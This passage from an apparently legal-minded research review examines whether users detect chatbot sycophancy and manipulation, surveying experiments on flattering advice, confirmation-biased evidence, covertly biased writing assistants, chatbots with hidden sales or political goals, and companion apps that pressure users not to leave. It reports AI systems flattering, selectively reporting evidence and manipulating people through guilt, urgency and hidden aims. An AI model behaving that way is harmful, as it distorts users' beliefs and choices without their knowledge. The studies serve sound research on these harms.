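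A user's suspicions are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose someone is as good as the teaching experts, catching 44 percent of wrong answers and doubting 10 percent of right ones. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, about 59 percent of this person's suspicions are correct. If only 2 percent of the answers are wrong, that share falls to about 8 percent. The user now accepts far fewer wrong answers, about one per hundred answers received instead of 14. But a person who learns from experience that most of their suspicions are unfounded may well stop checking.

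## Whether users notice sycophancy

When a chatbot tells a user they were right to skip a sister's wedding, its reply may contain no factual error for the user to notice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image, whether or not the model agrees with any factual claim. A chatbot can even flatter a user by contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

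Sycophancy can be harder to notice when it sounds like a counsellor's assessment rather than a compliment. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, models rarely wrote outright that the user was right. One test question came from someone who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

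Users also see only their own conversation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one quarrel from opposite sides. Without special instructions, the model cleared both parties of blame in 24.6 percent of the pairs, though some quarrels are nobody's fault. Someone who saw both verdicts would at least wonder whether the model was favouring whoever told the story, but each party would see only the verdict in their own favour.

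### Advice that seemed objective

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percent more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The study's main figure, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than people do, is the average of these two gaps. The gaps appear to be in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero and no rate can be 51 percent higher than zero. The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

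The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table gives the difference between the two groups on seven-point scales.

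| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt, after approval | Willingness to repair the conflict, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, advice supposedly from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Among participants who had received approving replies, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault when they wrote a message to the other person, compared with 75 percent of the other participants. Yet people rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the second experiment, participants trusted the advice less if they thought it came from an AI system, but the advice influenced their judgement just as much.

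According to Stanford, participants described the approving and disapproving versions as objective at the same rate, which suggests that they could not tell when an AI system was too agreeable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people can notice a slant without writing about it, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the study's preprint that they counted how often participants mentioned objectivity or fairness in written comments.

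The disapproving version was also slanted. In the live chat, it was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so participants seem to have overlooked a slant in both directions. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gaps in the table therefore combine the effect of approval with the effect of criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's study used different measures, but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the gaps in the table.

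Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the Cheng study, told Stanford that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". He said they don't realise that it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Jurafsky gave no figure for how many users are aware, but his remark is compatible with the finding on objectivity. Someone in a quarrel usually thinks they have a good case. When a chatbot agrees with them, an honest reply looks the same as a flattering one, and they would rather believe it is honest. So they can believe that chatbots flatter people and still think each verdict in their own favour is fair.

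In court, a developer could point out that users know chatbots flatter, and a user's lawyer could reply that users don't realise how the flattery affects their judgement.

### Two chatbots that seemed alike

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested detection more directly by having the same people use a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates with basic machine learning training to fix two programs that made poor predictions, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. One chatbot supported whatever the student believed was wrong with the program, and the other corrected misconceptions. Both ran on GPT-4.1, and the students were not told that the chatbots differed.

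Students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and about 5 percent with the agreeable one. They brought similar misconceptions to both and relied on both about equally. They rated the two as similarly helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it, so they had some sense that one session had gone better.

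Few students connected this with the chatbot agreeing with them. In interviews afterwards, seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot merely confirming their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed none. Some blamed themselves for the worse session. One thought they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open question. These guesses were sensible, because a chatbot's answers do depend on the prompt.

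The interviewers also asked about chatbots in real life, and 12 students recalled cases of excessive agreement. Only four of those 12 had described a sycophancy-related difference between the two chatbots in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. Having noticed sycophancy before seems to have helped students little in spotting it again, although the groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Frequent chatbot users were no more likely to notice it either, but the agreeable chatbot harmed the accuracy of their beliefs less. They may have learned to rely less on a chatbot's agreement without consciously recognising it as excessive.

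The students all came from one university and used each chatbot only briefly. Bo and colleagues had also designed the chatbots to differ only in how much they agreed with the user, so the agreeable one was not effusive. Several students said that in real life they treat an upbeat tone as a reason for doubt, and the design removed that cue.

### Agreement without praise

A chatbot can also be sycophantic in its choice of evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people first guess a narrower rule in puzzles like this, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on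 GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence for the next round.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

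The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. This comparison was exploratory, but the gap is large. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8 percent found the rule. Flattering language was therefore not needed to keep people from discovering it.

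Seeing only examples chosen to fit a guess misleads even a careful reasoner. Suppose a participant thinks the rules "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two" are equally likely. Suppose also that 100 possible sequences fit the first rule and only 10 of those fit the second. The participant guesses the second rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits. A random example would have a 1 in 10 chance of being 8-10-12 under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. A participant who assumes the example is random should therefore raise their confidence in the narrow rule from 50 to 91 percent, and to 99 percent after a second such example. A sequence picked at random from all 100 would have had a 90 percent chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

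In the general version, *h\** is the user's guess and *d* is the next piece of evidence:

impartial adviser: *d* ~ p(*d* | truth)

sycophantic adviser: *d* ~ p(*d* | *h\**)

The user updates as if the first line described the adviser, although the second line is the correct description. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average probability many users assign to each hypothesis is then the same after the conversation as before it, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user tends to become more confident in their own guess.

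The experiment measured this effect but did not ask people whether they had noticed anything. Participants who realised that the chatbot was choosing examples to suit them should not have become more confident, yet on average people did. The confidence figures are somewhat uncertain, because 16.1 percent of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those who saw confirming ones. The puzzle was also abstract, with nothing at stake. But every sequence obeyed the true rule, so checking the chatbot's statements would not have revealed the problem.

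### Users who catch it

Some users notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments posted on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users had learned to recognise exaggerated praise, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of a reply to a routine question. Others tested ChatGPT by submitting business ideas with deliberate flaws, posing as someone else, or giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Some noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they framed a question differently.

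Apart from the superlatives, these methods work because the user can compare the reply with something, either a second reply or a flaw they planted. A person who asks once about a real plan can't do this. Users also need to be somewhat suspicious already to run such a test. One user in the sample believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and stopped believing in it only after many people had come to see the praise as a deliberate part of ChatGPT's design.

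The sample cannot show how common detection is, because Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, and people who have never noticed it would not post about it. Not everyone who noticed it objected. By a rough count of emotional words, 10 percent of the discussion was positive about the behaviour and 9 percent was negative. Some users who were isolated or in distress valued the affirmation, and a few compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some therapists offer their clients.

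In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, after a public backlash against its sycophancy. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. A developer could cite the backlash as good evidence that ordinary people recognise flattery without help from researchers.

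But the model changed suddenly, which gave regular users an unusual chance to compare its replies with those from the week before. The ratings behind the problem also came from users, which suggests that many had rewarded the kind of reply that others complained about. Earlier versions were hardly impartial either. Cheng and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from months before the update, to write the approving replies for their first two experiments, and participants rated these replies more highly than the critical ones.

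### Whether only crude flattery stands out

The evidence partly supports the view that people notice gushing praise but miss quieter agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating a chatbot's replies that separates sycophancy into three parts, including excitement and obsequiousness (fawning). In its four studies, models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three. Excitement was associated with a favourable view of the chatbot, but obsequiousness was not. People can therefore recognise these qualities when asked about them in a questionnaire, and may still like some of them.

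Naveed and Fain tested whether stronger sycophancy puts people off. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an objective one, an ordinary one without special instructions, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent, the mild one 44.7 percent and the strong one 8.7 percent. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version.

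Participants gave the ordinary, mild and strong versions similar ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction, with no statistically significant differences. The objective version scored lower on respect and trust. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. It had instructions to remain respectful, but people used to agreeable chatbots may take ordinary disagreement as rudeness.

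Participants may have noticed the strong version's flattery and not minded it, so these results don't show that they missed it. The questions were also about policy, which gave participants little chance to see it abandon a correct answer. Naveed and Fain add that their instructions changed warmth and agreement together, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its opinions. Still, the ratings are evidence against the idea that users will reject a chatbot once its sycophancy becomes extreme. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably, so poor results would not have alerted them to sycophancy either.

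Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can tell chatbot styles apart when they try several. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic one and tended to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week experiment, participants who used only one of the chatbots could also say fairly accurately how validating or challenging it had been.

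People can often recognise that a chatbot is supportive. To recognise sycophancy, they must also judge that the support is unwarranted, which is hard because they usually ask about things they are unsure of. Someone unsure whether their business plan is good may not be able to tell whether a calm, favourable reply is right. Crude flattery, such as calling every question brilliant, is easier to catch because it is implausible.

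### When a perfect reasoner suspects flattery

Even if users can't identify a particular reply as sycophantic, a general suspicion might protect them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea on simulated users who reason perfectly. Their simulated user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking both answers equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

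1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side in proportion to how strongly they believe it. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe voices that view 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents evidence if necessary.
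4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues varied π, the fraction of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each value, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer, which they call a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

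A naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) with each report that favours it. After twelve more false-leaning reports than true-leaning ones, the user is 99 percent sure of the false answer. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens to half of simulated users when the chatbot is always sycophantic. The chatbot in the simulation has no aim of its own and amplifies whichever opinion the user happens to voice early on.

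Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps less than one might expect, because it can still choose which true evidence to report. When a user voices the false opinion, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − (3/5)²) that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it, and a sycophantic chatbot will report that piece. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40 percent of the time. If the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic, a naive user who is more than about 71 percent sure of the false answer will, on average, receive more evidence for it than against it.

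The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often it does so (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and estimates it from the conversation, much as Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that their participants allowed for the slant in a chatbot's advice. Informed users became falsely certain far less often than naive ones, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot agreed so regularly that they noticed and stopped trusting its reports. In this model too, crude sycophancy was easier to detect. A truthful sycophant misled informed users more than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths give fewer signs of sycophancy.

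The remaining risk to informed users is small. Someone who reasons correctly and is 99 percent sure should be wrong only about once in a hundred times, so false certainty can occur in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over all the values of π that the informed user thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

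They also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That holds only if the chatbot is the user's sole source of information, as it is in the model. A less logical person who also reads newspapers and talks to friends might fare better. On the other hand, no real user knows the chatbot's exact strategy or keeps a running estimate of its sycophancy over 100 exchanges, and some people start with a belief they want to confirm.

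Suspicion also failed to protect some real users. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. These cases can't show how often suspicion protects users, because people who grew suspicious and closed the conversation would seldom have made the news.

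## Whether users notice manipulation

Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic chatbot that had no aim of its own, so a user who began to suspect flattery had identified the whole problem. A user who suspects a system of manipulation still has to work out its aim.

### Three things to notice

Someone using the shopping assistant with a secret sponsor could fail to notice that it is steering them, which brand it favours, or how it steers them, for instance by leaving out a cheaper pair. They could also notice one of these and miss the others. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts how the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. Anyone who had asked about their sinuses could see that something was wrong.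 But a person who knows that a chatbot is arguing for a tax cut may not realise that it has left out every study with contrary findings.

The best-known theory of how people respond when they notice manipulation is the *persuasion knowledge model*, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. They argued that people learn over time what marketers want and which methods they use. When a sales pitch brings this knowledge to mind, people become sceptical and may resist. A shopper who reads "only two left at this price" may recognise a sales tactic and ignore it. If the theory is right, hiding the aim of a pitch works because it keeps people from using what they know.

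There is some evidence that people resist a chatbot's persuasion better when they recognise it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning about AI persuasion roughly halved its effect on political attitudes. But half of the effect remained, so people who recognise an attempt to persuade them can still change their minds. People also need to have learned a tactic to recognise it, and most adults have had decades of practice with advertisements but only a few years with chatbots.

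### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly set it to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in favour of social media. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people with that assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

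The researchers also asked participants whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10 percent of those who shared the assistant's view thought they were not, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. People therefore seem to notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it. Similarly, users in a quarrel are slow to question a chatbot that takes their side.

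These percentages are only a rough measure of detection. The question combined reasonableness and balance, but suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced. Some of the 30 percent may simply have disagreed with the assistant. Nobody rated a balanced assistant, so there is no false-alarm rate for comparison.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw an AI assistant's biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. For the second, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand.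 The suggestions again moved people towards the assistant's side on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them.

When the researchers told some participants that the suggestions were biased, their attitudes shifted just as much, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on people failing to notice the bias. New information doesn't fully explain it either, because people who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing changed their attitudes less than those who saw them as they typed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writing itself may be part of the cause, for example if people infer what they think from what they have just written. That could happen even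 to people who know about the bias.

People also sometimes knowingly accept a distortion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that writers objected to many of the ways AI changed their text, yet preferred the AI's version to their own about 58 percent of the time. Telling them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change this preference. They may have thought the clearer prose was worth the distortion.

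### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help the user, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency.

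| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Money: called the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
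| Emotions: called the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent for the neutral assistant's rate of harmful switches on money and 62.3 percent for the hidden goal. The effect would then be about 27 points instead of 33.)

The tactics did not lead more people to choose a harmful option, but in the decisions about money, more people mentioned an ulterior motive when the assistant used the tactics. This would fit with people recognising familiar sales tactics more easily than a hidden goal. But each group had only about 38 people, and the difference, roughly 11 people versus five, may be due to chance.

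The researchers counted only participants who mentioned ulterior motives without being asked. Nobody in the neutral group did so for the decisions about money, so those who did had probably noticed something real. But others may have had suspicions without mentioning them. The high ratings for helpfulness don't show that participants were largely unaware of the hidden goals, although Sabour and colleagues take them as evidence of this. A customer, for example, can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he is on commission.

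The experiments on decisions about money most resemble advertising within a chatbot's answers, because the hidden goal was often to sell something. But the product was a bad choice, and an alert user could have seen that. None of the experiments tested a paid recommendation for a good product, such as a good pair of running shoes, which would give the user even less to notice.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Google DeepMind, using its Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the chatbot, while the rest read one-sided information cards. The chatbot always had a covert goal, such as getting the person to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers also told one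 version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and another not to deceive anyone.

In the policy discussions, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's. Yet both versions changed people's positions about equally often, and more often than the cards did. The chatbot's effects were strongest on investment decisions and weakest on health, where the cards were unusually persuasive.

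People were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt. They may have recognised these tactics and resisted, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. But the chatbot may also have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations. Participants rated how objective and helpful the chatbot seemed, but the main results do not include how many realised it had a goal. The study is therefore good evidence that a chatbot with a covert goal can change what people believe and do, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice.

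*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared how far a chatbot shifted people's views with how persuasive they found it. The study had 616 participants in the United Kingdom, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group only recorded their own views. On an 11-point scale, a chatbot told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points in that direction, relative to the control group. One told to hold the opposite view moved people 0.38 points the other way. A third, with no assigned position, still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

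Participants found all three versions about equally persuasive, although one changed opinions more than twice as much as the others. They gave higher persuasiveness ratings when the chatbot was sycophantic, but sycophancy had no detectable link with how much their opinions changed. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to a conversation's effect on them. The researchers did not ask whether the chatbot seemed to have an aim, and some participants may have recognised its position easily.

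### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some manipulative tactics are visible in the conversation itself. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six popular apps that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They held short scripted conversations, ended each with a goodbye, and recorded 1,200 replies. On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The sixth, a wellness app, gave no such replies.

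The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion responded with one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages people sent | Would quit the app (0–100) | Would criticise it (0–100) |
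|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has "one more thing" to say before the user goes | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |

(The plain goodbye was friendlier in the first experiment than in the second.)

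The promise of "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest, for an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after a plain goodbye, and provoked no more ill will than the plain goodbye did. People who read the exchange still rated it, like the other four pressure tactics, as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, so they recognised the tactic to some extent but didn't mind it much. De Freitas and colleagues note that people's resistance may depend on how blatant a tactic is, which would explain why begging and grabbing provoked so much more ill will towards the app.

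However, the people who gave these ratings were reading someone else's conversation while answering a question about manipulation. Users in the live chat may have been less alert. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which the user replied to one of the pressure tactics. Everyone who replied to the "one more thing" message showed curiosity, and 4 percent reacted negatively. Of those who replied to the message about grabbing the user's arm, a third reacted negatively, and one asked whether it was a threat.

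Noticing a tactic did not always end the conversation. In these 250 conversations, three quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely. One offered to reconnect after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just tried to stop them leaving. Anger also made some people send more messages, apparently to tell the chatbot off. An app that measures success by the number of messages would count both the polite and the angry replies as successes.

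### Eight weeks of covert argument

Current AI systems can be very persuasive when they argue openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could also change opinions covertly while people used it for ordinary tasks. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

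For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. This version was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when it fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

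| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Higher rating for "trying to persuade me" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Higher rating for "biased" (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert group is compared with people who used the ordinary assistant, and the open-conversation group with people who chatted about autumn. The one-point change is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The change on the full attitude scale is, but only barely.

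People easily recognised the open attempt and still moved ten times as far as those in the covert group. Recognition may have weakened the effect, but this can't be tested because nobody had the same conversation without being able to tell that it was persuasive. Even so, recognition clearly did not provide much protection.

People in the covert group noticed very little. A difference of 0.13 standard deviations is like the gap between 40 and 35 percent of people suspecting an attempt to persuade. It could also come from a few people who noticed a great deal. The average rose by 0.13 points on the five-point scale, which would happen if one person in 30 went from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and nobody else changed. Also, 40 percent of the covert group had nothing to notice, because universal basic income never came up in their conversations. If only those who received the intended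 arguments became more suspicious, the difference among them would be about 0.25 standard deviations, which is still small.

People rated the covert assistant almost the same as the ordinary one, even though the researchers had told everyone at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. Ordinary users would probably notice even less. A developer could fairly cite the study as evidence that covert political persuasion does little harm, but much less easily as evidence that the danger is open and obvious.

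The covert arguments seem to have been weak mainly because they were rare and short. The assistant mentioned universal basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, typically in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even people who received the arguments shifted their opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and instructed the assistant to present it favourably to some of them. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as in the main experiment, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can therefore have a larger effect when people discuss the subject at length.

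Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting to persuade more people would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and that more users would then notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as before and used it about as often.

The trade-off is likely to be strongest in politics, which people seldom discuss with chatbots. Someone who asks for running shoes has already raised the subject, so a paid recommendation would not seem out of place. The biased writing suggestions also fit the context, because participants were already writing about the topic. The suggestions moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation about basic income, yet most participants called the suggestions balanced. The comparison is loose because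 the topics and measures differ, but it suggests that people can miss a strong influence as well as a weak one.

### From not noticing to being manipulated

A chatbot can change someone's mind without their noticing and still not have manipulated them. In the voice study, the chatbot with no assigned position moved people's opinions, but nobody had given it an aim to hide. Its influence might reflect a bias from training, which is a problem worth fixing but is different from a hidden aim.

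A person may also overlook an assistant's aim and change their mind for good reasons. Suppose a writing assistant with a secret bias against the death penalty mentions a wrongful execution that the user had never heard of. The user looks it up, finds that it happened and changes their view. The company hid the bias from them, and they might have looked for cases on the other side if they had known. But they used their own judgement throughout, and would probably keep the new opinion after learning of the bias. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs "persuasive efficacy" for a similar reason. The chatbot's replies mixed manipulative tactics with ordinary arguments, and either could have changed people's minds.

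The stronger evidence of manipulation comes from experiments that compare assistants that have a hidden goal with a harmless alternative. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people with the manipulative assistants chose harmful options far more often than people with the neutral one. The researchers knew which options were harmful, and the participants' own interests don't explain the difference. This is evidence of manipulation whether or not participants noticed it, because someone who suspected the assistant but followed its advice anyway was still worse off because of its hidden goal.

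People who fail to notice an attempt at manipulation may also not have been manipulated. Most of the covert group in Velez's experiment seem to have noticed nothing, and their opinions barely changed. If researchers had measured only awareness, they might have reported an alarming result.

Asking people about their awareness after a study has further limits, because people don't observe their own influences very well. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. They may have assumed that they would follow good advice and ignore bad advice. So when people deny that a writing assistant changed their mind, their denial is better evidence of what they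 believe about themselves than of whether their mind changed.

The wording of the question also matters. An open question, such as a request for general feedback, misses people who were suspicious but didn't think to mention it. A direct question about persuasion may create a suspicion that wasn't there during the conversation. Velez and colleagues asked people who had used the ordinary assistant the same question, so the small difference they found is more informative than the larger percentages from the writing experiments. The comparison still can't show when people became suspicious, and those who worked out the aim only when they reached the questionnaire had no chance to resist it.

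None of these experiments shows how many people could have named the assistant's aim. Someone who agreed that Velez's assistant was "trying to persuade me" might have been thinking of basic income, or of how it recommended a restaurant. To find out, researchers could ask participants to pick the aim from a list and see whether they choose correctly more often than people who used a neutral assistant. Users who only vaguely sense that they are being pushed cannot tell which recommendations to discount.

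## Whether children and teenagers recognise these failures

Hardly any researchers have given children and adults the same task, so there is little direct evidence on whether children miss false answers, undeserved praise and hidden aims more often than adults do. Some lawmakers assume they do. The AI LEAD Act, for instance, would presume that an AI risk is not open and obvious to anyone under 18. That rule covers both a child who has just learned to read and a 17-year-old who has used chatbots for years, though the 17-year-old may be more like an adult than like the child. Evidence that children miss these failures is also not enough to justify treating them differently, because adults often miss them too. It would have to show a difference between the two groups.

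### Under 8

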